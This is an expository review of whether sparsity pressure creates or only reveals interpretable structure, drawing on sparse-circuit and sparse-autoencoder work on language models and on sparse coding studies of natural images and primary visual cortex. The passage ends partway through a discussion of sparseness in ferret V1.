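# Whether sparsity pressure creates interpretable structure or only reveals it

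## What sparsity pressure is and what creating or revealing would mean

Mechanistic interpretability studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs, down to their individual parts. Most networks do not divide into parts that a person can understand. Some of the field's clearest results come from putting sparsity pressure on a network or on a tool used to analyze it. Sparsity pressure is any penalty, constraint or design choice that pushes the network or tool to use few active units or few nonzero connections. It is an open question whether this pressure creates the interpretable structure or only reveals it.

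In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the connections inside them to be exactly zero. A Python string that opens with a single quotation mark must close with one, and in one of these models the researchers identified the whole mechanism for this task, which has 12 parts joined by 9 connections. Ordinary language models also close strings correctly, but nobody yet knows whether they do it the same way. If they do, sparse training revealed a mechanism that ordinary networks share; otherwise, the researchers have accurately described one small model, and their finding may have little bearing on the systems people use.

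### Neurons, features and circuits

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer takes this stream as input and adds its output to it. Attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on one token at a time, and a "neuron" is one hidden unit of an MLP layer. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one part affects another, and they stay fixed afterwards. Activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular input. In the simplest design, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream and passes it through a nonlinear function to get a single activation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone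 and Dunlap, 2026) describes the neuron as then adding that activation times one fixed vector back to the stream.

A dense model is trained without a constraint that sets most weights to zero, so each neuron connects to thousands of others. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that the string-closing model was based on a bet that a network with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections, would be easier to understand.

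A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "inside a quoted string". Reading a network would be easy if each neuron were monosemantic, meaning it responded to only one feature. Many neurons instead look polysemantic, meaning they seem to respond to several unrelated features. The best-known example, revisited in Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that whether a neuron is polysemantic depends partly on what one counts as a single concept, and that responses that look unrelated can serve the same computation.

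The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two is −0.5. When one feature is active at strength 1, the other two read −0.5, which a threshold at zero removes. When two are active at strength 1, each reads only 0.5, and when all three are, they cancel out. The scheme works as long as few features are active together, which is one reason researchers expect a search for sparse descriptions to recover the features.

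If the hypothesis holds, a dense model approximates a much larger network with sparse and untangled connections, which sparsity pressure could reveal. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe the corresponding hope for weights, that some effective connections between features may be side effects of squeezing everything through a residual stream with too few dimensions. Identifying and deleting these connections would then leave the sparse model underneath.

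Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic image-model examples. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects it only in the residual stream. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) doubts the more basic assumption that a feature corresponds to a direction. Hewitt found a single vector that, when added to a model's activations, steered the model towards a different task at each of four strengths.

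A circuit is a small set of units and connections said to carry out one behaviour of a model. Gao and colleagues define the units, or nodes, as single neurons, single attention channels, and single points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The connections, or edges, are all the nonzero weights between nodes. To find a circuit, they search for the smallest set of nodes that still does the task when every other node is ablated, which here means frozen at its average activation. They also ablate only the circuit and confirm that the behaviour breaks.

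### Where the pressure acts and how to measure it

Researchers can apply sparsity pressure to a tool they fit to a finished network, or to the network itself as it trains. The main example of such a tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units of a much larger layer. Fitting an SAE does not change the original network's weights. Applying the pressure during training does change the network. It can act on activations, so that only a small share of units is active on any one input (activation sparsity), or on weights, so that only a small share of connections is nonzero (weight sparsity).

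All three pressures together produced the string-closing circuit. In the sparsest OpenAI models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, and only 1 activation in 4 is kept at each node location. The search that extracts the circuit also penalizes size. The search alone does not explain why the circuits are small, because Gao and colleagues ran it on a dense model with the same pretraining loss and got circuits roughly 16 times larger. The effects of the other two pressures are harder to separate, because the residual stream became sparser as the weights did.

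Most forms of the pressure fit one formula:

total loss = task loss + λ × S

S measures how much is in use, and λ sets how heavily S counts relative to the task loss. When λ is zero, there is no sparsity pressure. For an SAE, the task loss is the error in rebuilding the activations. In the OpenAI circuit search, it is the error on the task, and S is the number of nodes kept. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), too little sparsity in an SAE leaves features mixed, and too much discards information. A hard limit can replace the penalty. Gao and colleagues held weights at a chosen sparsity by setting all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero after every training step.

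Three measures of sparsity are common in this literature. L0 is the number of nonzero entries in a list, and L1 is the sum of their absolute values. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distances from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is high when a few values lie far from the rest. The lists below have the same sum of squares to within 0.05%.

| Five activations | L0 | L1 | Kurtosis |
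|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 | 1 | 10 | 3.25 |
| 0.1, −0.1, 10, 0.1, −0.1 | 5 | 10.4 | 3.25 |
| 5, −5, 5, −5, 0 | 4 | 20 | 1.25 |

The middle list is the top one with a little noise added. The noise makes it the least sparse of the three by L0 but barely changes its L1 or kurtosis. Gao and colleagues use kurtosis for the residual stream for this reason, since residual stream entries are rarely exactly zero. L0 is also hard to train with because it does not change when a value shrinks slightly, so gradient descent, which works by small adjustments, gets no signal from it. L1 falls steadily as values shrink, which makes it a convenient substitute, but training with it also shrinks the large values that should be preserved.

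### Four possible answers

The categories "created" and "revealed" are too coarse to describe the evidence. This report introduces the four-way distinction below, and the papers do not use its labels.

Structure is *revealed* if it is present in the system without the pressure and if methods that carry no sparsity penalty also find it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence of this kind, reporting that the MLP neurons of ordinary models are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. A more direct test is to change the component of the original model that the description singles out and see whether behaviour changes as predicted. Gao and colleagues tried this by training a sparse model together with "bridges", which map its activations to those of a dense model and back. When they edited the sparse model's representation of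 quote type and used a bridge to apply the edit to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. This is good evidence that the dense model represents quote type in a place the bridge can map to, but it doesn't establish whether the dense model's connections around that place resemble the sparse circuit.

Structure is *selected* if several descriptions fit equally well and sparsity pressure determines which one results. For example, a tool might describe activations with two units, exactly one of which is active on each input, so that the codes are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If both axes are rotated by 45 degrees and the tool's directions are adjusted to match, the rebuilt activations are identical, but each code now has two nonzero entries of about 0.71 in size, and its L1 norm rises from 1 to about 1.41. The L1 penalty therefore favors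 the original code, even though the reconstruction error is the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives this as the reason sparsity helps at all, since without it a rotated code would do as well as the original. The favored code may also match the units the network really uses, but a good fit is not evidence that it does.

Researchers test for selection by repeating the procedure with another random seed. If runs that fit equally well return different features, the data and assumptions do not determine a single answer, which statisticians call a failure of identifiability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes this from estimation error, the scatter from finite data and imperfect fitting, and describes it as the deeper problem. Agreement across seeds does not rule out selection, because the same penalty can push every run to the same choice. Changing the penalty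 or the number of units allowed is a stricter test.

Structure is *built in* if the pressure changed the trained system so that the structure is real there and absent from systems trained without the pressure. This can happen only when the pressure acts during training. The test is to run the same search on a matched dense model, trained on the same data to a similar level of ability with no constraint on its weights. If the search finds no comparable circuit there, the structure belongs to the sparse model. The 16-fold difference in circuit size is evidence for this, at least for the wiring. But size is a crude comparison, and the results of finer ones can depend on how they are made. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict steps in short formal proofs, in a dense version and at four levels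 of weight sparsity. They then compared circuits from the dense version with those from the version with 75% of its weights at zero. The overlap was low, and sometimes close to chance, when measured by groups of connections. When measured by attention heads, it was high as long as a fixed rule broke ties between equally scored heads, but it fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, which shows that a good part of the apparent agreement came from the tie-breaking rule.

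Structure is *imposed* if the tool displays something the system lacks. The standard check is to run the whole analysis on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using standard statistics, found an apparent response. The paper tests BERT, a language model, with random weights. A simple classifier trained on its activations for 300 film-review sentences could still predict, better than chance, whether a review was favourable. SAEs trained on randomly initialised transformers also return features that look interpretable.

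Such a result does not show that the tool imposes everything it finds in a trained network. Text has its own structure, and a random network preserves much of it, so the tool may be correctly describing structure in the text that the researcher wrongly attributes to the network. The control does give a baseline that results from a trained network have to beat, and beating chance is not enough. Researchers can also randomise the tool instead of the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions that had some parts frozen at random values. The fully trained SAEs explained more of the variance in the activations in all 30 comparisons, but in a test of editing the model's behaviour their advantage was statistically significant in only 20.

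Sparsity pressure can reveal structure at one level of detail and create it at another. An ordinary model might close strings by the same steps as the sparse one, detecting a quotation mark, recording its type and copying that type to the end, but spread each step over thousands of weights. Sparsity pressure would then have revealed the algorithm but created the 12-node wiring. Much of the disagreement over sparse models is about which level matters.

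### What counts as a model without the pressure

The matched dense model and the intervention on the original model both require an untreated system to compare with. Frontier models, the most capable ones in use, are only roughly "unregularized", a term people often use for ordinary models to mean that their training includes no penalty beyond the task itself.

Published recipes for training large models nearly always include weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. The OpenAI sparse models used it too, at a common setting of 0.1. Because the shrinkage is proportional to each weight's size, it does not by itself produce exact zeros. Within a single layer it even works against sparsity, because it acts like a penalty on the sum of squared weights. A total weight of 10 on one connection gives a penalty of 100, while the same total spread evenly over five connections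 gives 20. The effect is less simple across stacked layers, where a signal path depends on the product of its weights and decay can shrink a little-used path to almost nothing.

Many frontier models also use mixture-of-experts routing, which divides the MLP layers into many blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. Gao and colleagues class these models as weight-dense because almost all their weights are nonzero. But most of the neurons do not run on any given token, so the routing is a coarse form of activation sparsity that the designers chose. This affects how to read recent evidence about ordinary models. Tigges and colleagues report that they could remove the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations with a 2.9% increase in loss, but the model they tested is a mixture of experts. In a self-described informal essay, Cammarata finds neurons about equally readable in models with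 and without such routing, which suggests that the routing is not what makes them readable.

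## How a sparseness penalty produced edge detectors from natural images

Neuroscientists argued over a version of this question long before anyone trained a sparse language model. Many nerve cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, respond best to an edge or bar at one place and one angle. These are called simple cells, and the pattern of light and dark that drives each one is its receptive field. These fields are localised (they cover a small part of the scene), oriented (they stretch along one direction) and bandpass (they respond to detail within a limited range of coarseness). In 1996, Olshausen and Field's *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* showed that an algorithm with no information about the brain learns similar patterns from photographs if a penalty pushes it to describe the photographs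 sparsely.

### Learning a code for image patches

The data came from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, each 512 by 512 pixels. Olshausen and Field first filtered them. In natural scenes coarse variation is much stronger than fine detail and would dominate any measure of error, so the filter evened out the two. It also removed the very finest detail, where the pixel grid creates artefacts. They then cut out patches of 16 by 16 pixels and modelled each patch as a weighted sum:

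I(x, y) = Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

Here I(x, y) is the brightness at one pixel. Each φᵢ is a basis function, a 16-by-16 pattern that all patches share, and the coefficient aᵢ is the amount of that pattern in this patch. The main experiment used 192 basis functions. The basis functions correspond to the feature directions of a sparse autoencoder, and the coefficients to its activations.

The algorithm chooses both sets of numbers to minimise a cost:

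E = Σₓ,ᵧ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first term is the squared error in rebuilding the patch, and the second is the sparseness penalty, in which σ is a scaling constant. For S, Olshausen and Field tried |x|, which gives the L1 penalty, as well as log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²), and got qualitatively similar results from all three. All three give a lower penalty when activity is concentrated in one coefficient than when it is split between two with the same sum of squares.

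Training starts from random basis functions and alternates between two steps. With the basis functions fixed, the algorithm searches for the coefficients that minimise E for each patch. When basis functions overlap, the penalty is lower if one of them represents a piece of the patch than if several share it. With the coefficients fixed, the algorithm adjusts each φᵢ in proportion to aᵢ times the residual, the part of the patch that the current code fails to rebuild. This changes the active basis functions so that they capture a little of what was missing. Olshausen and Field made one update per 100 patches, and the basis functions settled after about 4,000 updates. They also rescaled the basis functions throughout so that every coefficient kept the same variance. Otherwise the penalty could have fallen simply because the basis functions grew and the coefficients shrank.

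The learned basis functions were localised, oriented and bandpass, apart from a few coarse ones. They roughly matched simple cells: their average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves (an octave is a doubling of spatial frequency), compared with about 1.5 for simple cells, and their average length-to-width ratio was 1.3, compared with about 2.

The coefficients also became sparser during training. Their kurtosis was 7.0 with the initial random basis functions and rose to 20 with the learned ones. Since the penalty alone made the coefficients of random patterns look sparse, the increase in kurtosis, rather than its final value, is the evidence that the algorithm found something in the photographs.

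### What the photographs contribute

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a useful comparison because it has no sparseness term. It finds orthogonal patterns that capture as much of the variance as possible and whose coefficients are uncorrelated. When Olshausen and Field applied it to 8-by-8 patches of natural scenes, the patterns spread across the whole patch, and the great majority did not resemble any known receptive field.

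PCA produces identical-looking patterns from natural images and from images whose phases have been scrambled. Any image is a sum of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase, which fixes where its crests fall. At an edge, waves of many frequencies line up. Scrambling the phases destroys the edges but preserves the amplitudes, and therefore the correlations between pairs of pixels, which are all that PCA uses. *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) used a picture of squiggly lines to show that pairwise statistics don't capture such structure. An image synthesised to match the statistics of all pixel pairs within an 8-pixel radius contained no lines, but one that matched the statistics of 3-by-3 blocks did.

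A sparseness penalty responds to this higher-order structure but can't create it. Suppose the data are Gaussian noise, whitened to remove correlations and give every direction the same variance. The data then have the same bell-shaped distribution along every direction. Rotating a code that rebuilds the data exactly leaves its average penalty unchanged, so the penalty doesn't favor edges over other features. Phase-scrambled photographs are close to this case.

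The artificial images in the *Emergence* paper also show that the result depends on the data. Olshausen and Field built three sets of images from known sparse parts, using single pixels for one, gratings that fill the whole patch for another, and Gabor functions, which are small striped blobs much like simple-cell receptive fields, for the third. Starting from random patterns, the algorithm recovered the parts used in each set. This is good evidence that the penalty doesn't turn everything into localised edges, since the algorithm returned patch-wide gratings when the data consisted of them. But all three sets were sparse sums, so the tests establish that the algorithm can find sparse parts where they exist, not that photographs have any.

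### Two claims in one result

Olshausen and Field concluded that the result should not surprise anyone, because natural scenes contain localised, oriented structure and the algorithm had picked it up. They drew a stronger conclusion about brains in the *Natural image statistics* paper, where they called the result, together with similar ones from other groups, a "compelling functional explanation" of simple cells in terms of a sparse coding strategy.

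The claim about photographs and the claim about brains need different evidence. Photographs could be sparse sums of edges even if no animal had a cell that detects edges, and V1 could contain edge detectors for reasons unrelated to keeping activity sparse. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), a follow-up paper, presents the claim about brains as a question in its subtitle, "A strategy employed by V1?"

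Support for both claims seemed to come from a method with a different starting point. Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, used independent component analysis (ICA), which assumes that each image patch x is a mixture x = As of hidden causes s and looks for a matrix of filters W such that the outputs u = Wx recover them. Making the outputs uncorrelated does not determine W. For outputs of equal variance the condition is

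WᵀW = ⟨xxᵀ⟩⁻¹

where the right-hand side is the inverse of the pixels' covariance matrix, and rotating the outputs of any solution gives another solution. PCA, suitably rescaled, is one of them. Another is symmetric whitening, whose filters are spots with a centre one pixel wide. ICA chooses among the solutions by asking for outputs that are statistically independent, so that the value of one carries no information about another. Bell and Sejnowski's algorithm pursued this by passing each output through an S-shaped function and adjusting W to maximise the joint entropy of the results.

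ICA trained on 17,595 patches of four natural scenes produced 144 filters, which were localised and mostly oriented. Their outputs were also sparser than those of symmetric whitening or PCA, with an average kurtosis of 10.04, compared with 4.5 and 3.74 respectively. These figures have 3 subtracted so that a Gaussian scores zero.

The agreement between the two methods is weaker support than it seems. An S-shaped function of this kind works when the hidden causes have heavier tails than a Gaussian, so the algorithm favoured sparse outputs even though its stated goal was independence. Bell and Sejnowski suggested that the results were alike because both methods produce perhaps the sparsest outputs possible. The match also depended on preprocessing. The patterns that their causes contributed to the image were at first oriented but not localised, unlike those in the 1996 paper. When they ran ICA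 on Olshausen's filtered photographs, they also got localised patches at several scales.

### Are images sparse sums of edges?

Baddeley objected in 1996 that high kurtosis is a poor sign of interesting structure, because local contrast in natural images varies. Some regions are busy and others, such as sky, are nearly blank. Suppose a filter's output is u = c × z, where z is Gaussian with variance 1 and c is the contrast of the patch, independent of z. Then

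kurtosis of u = 3 × E[c⁴] / (E[c²])²

with E denoting an average over patches. If the contrast is 1 in nine patches out of ten and 4 in the tenth, the kurtosis is 12.7, or 9.7 on the scale where a Gaussian scores zero. That is close to the figure for the ICA filters, and the shape of the filter appears nowhere in the calculation.

In this simple form, the objection explains why every filter gives sparse-looking outputs, but not why ICA filters score so much higher than PCA filters. Contrast that varies within a patch could account for some of the difference, since a small filter covers one busy or blank area while a patch-wide filter averages over several. If so, the smallest filters should score highest. Baddeley argued that maximising kurtosis would produce filters only two pixels wide. Bell and Sejnowski conceded that their results partly supported this, since very thin edge detectors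 dominated the set, but they thought it debatable whether such filters were unrealistic.

Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, asked how much an image code gains from having oriented filters at all. Their main measure was redundancy, the amount by which the entropies of the separate outputs exceed the entropy of all the outputs together:

redundancy = Σᵢ H(yᵢ) − H(y)

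Redundancy is zero when the outputs y are independent. The baseline was random whitening, which removes the correlations between pixels and then applies an arbitrary rotation, so the filters have no orderly shape. On grey images, this baseline cut redundancy by 3.13 bits per output compared with raw pixels. ICA, with its oriented filters, cut it by a further 0.08 bits, or 2.4% of the total reduction. On colour images, ICA's share was 3.2%. Results were similar for larger patches. In a compression test, a standard form of PCA needed up to 1 bit per output less than ICA for the same reconstruction error.

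Eichhorn and colleagues also fitted a model in which the probability of a whitened patch depends only on its overall contrast. The model has two adjustable parameters, and no filter shape fits better than another under it. It improved the fit to grey images by 0.29 bits per output over random whitening, while ICA improved it by 0.09. Varying contrast, which was Baddeley's explanation, therefore accounts for more of the non-Gaussian structure in photographs than independent edges do.

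Eichhorn and colleagues tested independence more directly by shuffling each ICA output's values among patches, separately for every output. If the outputs were independent, this would leave the statistics unchanged. But converting the shuffled outputs back to the random code gave nearly Gaussian distributions, whereas real patches give sharply peaked ones. Natural images are therefore not sums of independent sparse edges, at least not in the form ICA assumes.

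Still, the edges reflect a real regularity in photographs, though a small one by these measures. ICA reliably returns oriented filters, which it would not do if contrast were the only structure left after whitening. An optimiser will find the minimum of a loss function whether the slope leading to it is steep or shallow, so the sharpness of the learned filters doesn't show how much they matter.

Defenders of sparse coding had reported larger gains. In *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes*, Lewicki and Olshausen (1999) treated the penalty on |aᵢ| as an assumption that each coefficient follows a Laplacian distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails. This let them compare codes by how many bits an image needs, and their learned codes needed fewer bits than standard Fourier and wavelet codes. Eichhorn and colleagues put the improvement at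 15–20% but noted that the images had already been filtered. The filter removed much of the pairwise correlation, which makes the remaining structure look larger by comparison.

Eichhorn and colleagues acknowledged limits to their criticism. They tested linear filters, not Olshausen and Field's full model, which allows for noise and for more basis functions than pixels, and they expected that model to fit about as well as the contrast model or better. They also accepted that higher-order structure matters for perception even where it adds few bits, as textures demonstrate, but they doubted that oriented filters capture much of it. Patches generated from the ICA model looked no more like real photographs than patches from the random model.

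### Does the match explain V1?

The claim about brains depends on how many other explanations predict the same receptive fields. Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle in receptive field formation*, showed that there are many. A Hebbian rule changes a connection according to the joint activity of the cells at its two ends. In the versions they studied, the change in a cell's input weights w is

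Δw ∝ x f(wᵀx)

where x is the input and f is a nonlinear function that combines the cell's response curve with its learning rule. For a single unit, sparse coding turns out to be one case of this formula, with the choice of penalty fixing f. ICA algorithms are others. Brito and Gerstner tried ten functions on whitened natural images, and seven of them gave localised, oriented filters. Reversing the sign of any of those seven gave random-looking patterns. The exceptions were a linear function and two symmetric ones, which gave no oriented filters with either sign.

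Brito and Gerstner concluded that localised receptive fields require neither sparse network activity nor more units than inputs. That weakens the case for a sparseness penalty in V1, but the learning rule still has to favour sparse-looking outputs, even without an explicit penalty. The functions that produce these fields push a cell towards heavy-tailed outputs, and the reversed functions push it away from them.

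Localised filters can also emerge without a sparseness penalty. The image classifier AlexNet learned them in its first layer with no explicit sparsity term, as Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025) point out in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*. To find out why, they studied small networks, down to a single neuron, that learn to distinguish two classes of artificial input differing in how far correlations extend between positions. These networks developed localised filters although the training objective rewarded neither sparseness nor independence. The inputs that promoted localisation most strongly took only the values +1 and −1, which gives the lowest possible kurtosis.

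Gaussian inputs produced no localised filters, and neither did inputs from other elliptical distributions, even those with high kurtosis. This result also bears on Baddeley's objection, because a Gaussian pattern multiplied by a varying contrast has an elliptical distribution. Varying contrast can make outputs look sparse, but it does not produce localised filters in these networks. The artificial inputs were mostly one-dimensional, so the theory explains how filters become localised but not how they become oriented.

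Some defenders of sparse coding reply that the shape of a filter is too easy a test and that the models should be compared on how cells respond. *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* compared three models trained on a million natural image patches. All three learned oriented filters, but the sparse coding model's units were the most selective for orientation. These units inhibit one another, unlike those in the other two models, and some V1 cells in macaques appear more selective than a single layer without such competition can be.

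On the same measure, *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* also found a mismatch between sparse coding and macaque cells. All the sparseness penalties it compared produced mostly sharply tuned units, whereas macaque cells are spread fairly evenly from sharp to broad tuning. Sparse coding may therefore explain the most selective cells better than the population as a whole. Similarly, the neuroscientist Ringach found important differences between ICA components and the receptive fields of macaque simple cells, according to *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis*.

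Recordings from young ferrets posed a further challenge to sparse coding, because V1 activity became less sparse as the animals matured. In *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013) replied that sparse coding does not predict that sparseness must rise during learning. They reran Olshausen and Field's original code and changed only the size of the random starting patterns. Sparseness rose during learning when the patterns started large and fell when they started small. Small patterns need large coefficients to rebuild an image, and the penalty on those is so heavy that many units start out nearly silent. Sparseness could also fall during learning in Zylberberg and DeWeese's own model, whose learned receptive fields agreed well with those of 250 macaque simple cells.

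The reply reconciles the theory with the ferret data, but if sparseness may either rise or fall during learning, observing the change can't confirm the theory. A match in receptive-field shape can't confirm it either, because sparse coding, ICA and a broad family of Hebbian rules all predict that match. The match is evidence that V1 has adapted to the higher-order statistics of natural scenes, but it doesn't show what objective, if any, the cortex optimises.

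For the photographs, the closest of the four answers is that the penalty *selected* the edges, since nothing favours the edge code without it or some other nonlinear preference. But the result depends on the data as much as on the penalty. When Olshausen and Field built images from single pixels or gratings, the same objective recovered those instead of edges.

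## Whether real brains are driven towards sparse activity

The match between learned filters and receptive fields does not show what the visual cortex optimises, so neuroscientists have also measured how sparse its activity is. Arguments about these measurements often conflate three claims: that cortical activity is sparse, that something in the brain drives it to be sparse, and that sparseness is why single nerve cells look interpretable. Evidence for the first does not by itself support the other two. A cell that responds only to vertical edges is silent most of the time because it is selective, even if nothing in the brain drives its activity to be sparse.

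### Lifetime and population sparseness

Lifetime sparseness describes how unevenly one cell responds to many images. Population sparseness describes how unevenly many cells respond to one image. Several of the studies below use the same formula for both:

S = [1 − (Σᵢ rᵢ/n)² / (Σᵢ rᵢ²/n)] / (1 − 1/n)

Here rᵢ is a firing rate, and i runs over n images or film frames for lifetime sparseness and over n cells for population sparseness. S is 0 when all responses are equal and 1 when only one differs from zero. Responses of 8, 4, 0 and 0 have a mean of 3, which squares to 9, and a mean square of 20, so S = (1 − 9/20)/(1 − 1/4) = 0.73.

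A cortex could have high population sparseness and low lifetime sparseness, or the reverse. If one cell out of four fires equally to every image and the other three never fire, population sparseness is 1 for every image, but the active cell's lifetime sparseness is 0 and its firing carries no information about which image is present. If instead all four cells fire equally to one image and to nothing else, each has a lifetime sparseness of 1, but the population sparseness for that image is 0.

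S doesn't change when every rate doubles, but it does change when cells gain or lose background firing. For example, adding 2 to each of the responses 10, 0, 0 and 0 lowers S from 1 to 0.64. A useful reference value is 0.5. *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex* (Berkes, White and Fiser, 2009) gives this value for responses that follow an exponential distribution, in which low rates are common and higher ones become steadily rarer.

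### How sparse the visual cortex is

Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, recorded 61 V1 cells in two awake macaques. They showed the monkeys films that imitated what a cell would see as the monkey's gaze moved around a photograph. Mean lifetime sparseness was 41% when the film covered only the cell's receptive field, and rose to 52%, 61% and 62% when the film was two, three and four times as wide. Stimuli outside the receptive field cannot make the cell fire on their own, but they change its response, and they suppressed firing about 4.5 times as often as they increased it. Sparse coding models rely on such suppression because units that could represent the same piece of an image have to compete.

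Vinje and Gallant concluded that V1 uses a sparse code matched to the sparse structure of natural scenes. Their data support the claim that the code is sparse better than the claim that it is matched to natural scenes. In a control with 22 cells, random sequences of gratings gave sparseness values that did not differ significantly from those for natural films. Measured sparseness also depends on the time scale. Averaging each cell's responses over a whole fixation, rather than using individual 13.8-millisecond frames, lowered the range from 41–62% to 23–45%.

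In *The Sparseness of Neuronal Responses in Ferret Primary Visual Cortex*, Tolhurst, Smyth and Thompson (2009) recorded from 89 cells in anaesthetised ferrets while flashing natural scenes. Twelve of the cells responded to fewer than 5% of the images, but half responded to more than 25%. Responses to the same image also varied from one showing to the next, which inflated the sparseness measures. Tolhurst and colleagues judged the results incompatible with a code in which cells fire rarely but reliably.

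Imaging a large population at once gives a far lower figure. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* (2018) found that a natural image drove only about 0.5% of cells in awake macaques to at least half their maximum response. Much of the gap with the older recordings comes from different definitions of an active cell. A cell can respond weakly to a quarter of all images and still reach half its maximum for very few of them. Using more images is also likely to raise each cell's maximum recorded response, which makes the half-maximum threshold harder to reach.

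Recording methods bias the figures too. Homann, Kim and colleagues (2021) point out in *Passive Exposure Sparsifies Neural Activity in the Primary Visual Cortex* that early electrode recordings favoured highly active cells and so made the cortex look less sparse than it is. Imaging may make it look more sparse, because it tracks a fluorescent signal that follows calcium inside the cell and can miss isolated spikes. *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons recorded with two-photon imaging* compared 41,578 imaged cells from the Allen Institute's survey of mouse visual cortex with electrode recordings from the same areas. A larger share of cells responded in the electrode recordings, while the imaged cells looked more selective. In the imaging survey itself, the largest class of cells responded reliably to none of the stimuli, which included gratings, natural scenes and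 films. These cells raise population sparseness, but the survey may not have included the stimuli they respond to.

Cells in visual cortex are far from equally active, but how sparse their activity is depends heavily on how sparseness is defined and the instrument used to measure it. No single number can show that the cortex is as sparse as it could usefully be.

### What a limit on energy would produce

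People usually expect a drive towards sparseness because spikes use a lot of energy. Homann and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that the cortex's energy budget may keep the average firing rate of its cells low. If each spike uses about the same amount of energy, total energy use rises with the sum of the firing rates, which is the L1 norm, so a limit on energy is a form of sparsity pressure.

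Such a limit does not by itself concentrate activity in a few cells. Four cells firing at 2.5 spikes per second use as many spikes as one cell firing at 10 with three silent, though S is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. If the cells must also carry as much information as possible, the limit favors an exponential distribution of firing rates, which has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given mean. For a long list of such rates, S is 0.5, because the mean square is twice the squared mean. The 41–62% range that Vinje and Gallant measured includes this value.

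*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026) cites approximately exponential spike counts in V1 and in the inferior temporal cortex, a later visual area, and describes visual neurons as "distributed rather than strongly sparse". It also cites findings that sparseness does not increase from V1 to V4, an intermediate stage, although it should if each area made the code sparser than the last. Moderate sparseness may result from cells conveying as much as possible with a limited number of spikes. This account is tentative because many distributions other than the exponential also have an S near 0.5.

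Measured firing rates match the energy estimates only roughly. Tolhurst and colleagues found a median rate of 4.1 spikes per second in ferrets, slightly above the rate they expected from the energy that spikes use. Neurons in macaque visual cortex also fire faster than such estimates allow when the animals perform a demanding visual task.

### The case against active sparsification

Berkes and colleagues argued that absolute values of S can't show whether the cortex optimises sparseness, because nobody has a reference value for an optimised cortex. They instead looked at how sparseness changes, using a sparse coding model to predict the changes.

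Like Olshausen and Field's model, the one used by Berkes and colleagues treats an image as a sum of learned patterns and favours explanations that use few of them. For example, suppose the input is y = x₁ + 1.3x₂ = 2, where x₁ and x₂ are the activities of two units. Infinitely many pairs fit, including x₁ = 1 with x₂ ≈ 0.77, but the sparse solutions are x₁ = 2 with x₂ = 0, and x₁ = 0 with x₂ ≈ 1.54. To reach a sparse solution, the units have to compete, so that when one accounts for the input the other becomes inactive. Berkes and colleagues called this process active sparsification. In a neural network version of the model, recurrent connections between units make the competition possible.

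They simulated this network on patches of natural images and measured lifetime sparseness, population sparseness and the share of units with activity below a threshold. All three rose as the model learned and fell when the researchers weakened the trained model's recurrent connections, because each unit then responded to the input regardless of what the other units already accounted for. If V1 works this way, its activity should become sparser as a young animal gains visual experience. It should also become less sparse under anaesthesia, which disrupts recurrent and feedback signals in the cortex but leaves most of the input from the eyes intact.

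In the animal recordings, by contrast, activity became less sparse with age and more interdependent across electrodes. Berkes and colleagues implanted 16 electrodes in V1 in each of 15 ferrets, aged from 29 or 30 days, when the eyes open, to 151 days, when ferrets are adult. They showed the alert animals the trailer for *The Matrix*. All three measures of sparseness fell with age, with rank correlations of −0.65 for lifetime sparseness, −0.75 for population sparseness and −0.79 for the share below threshold.

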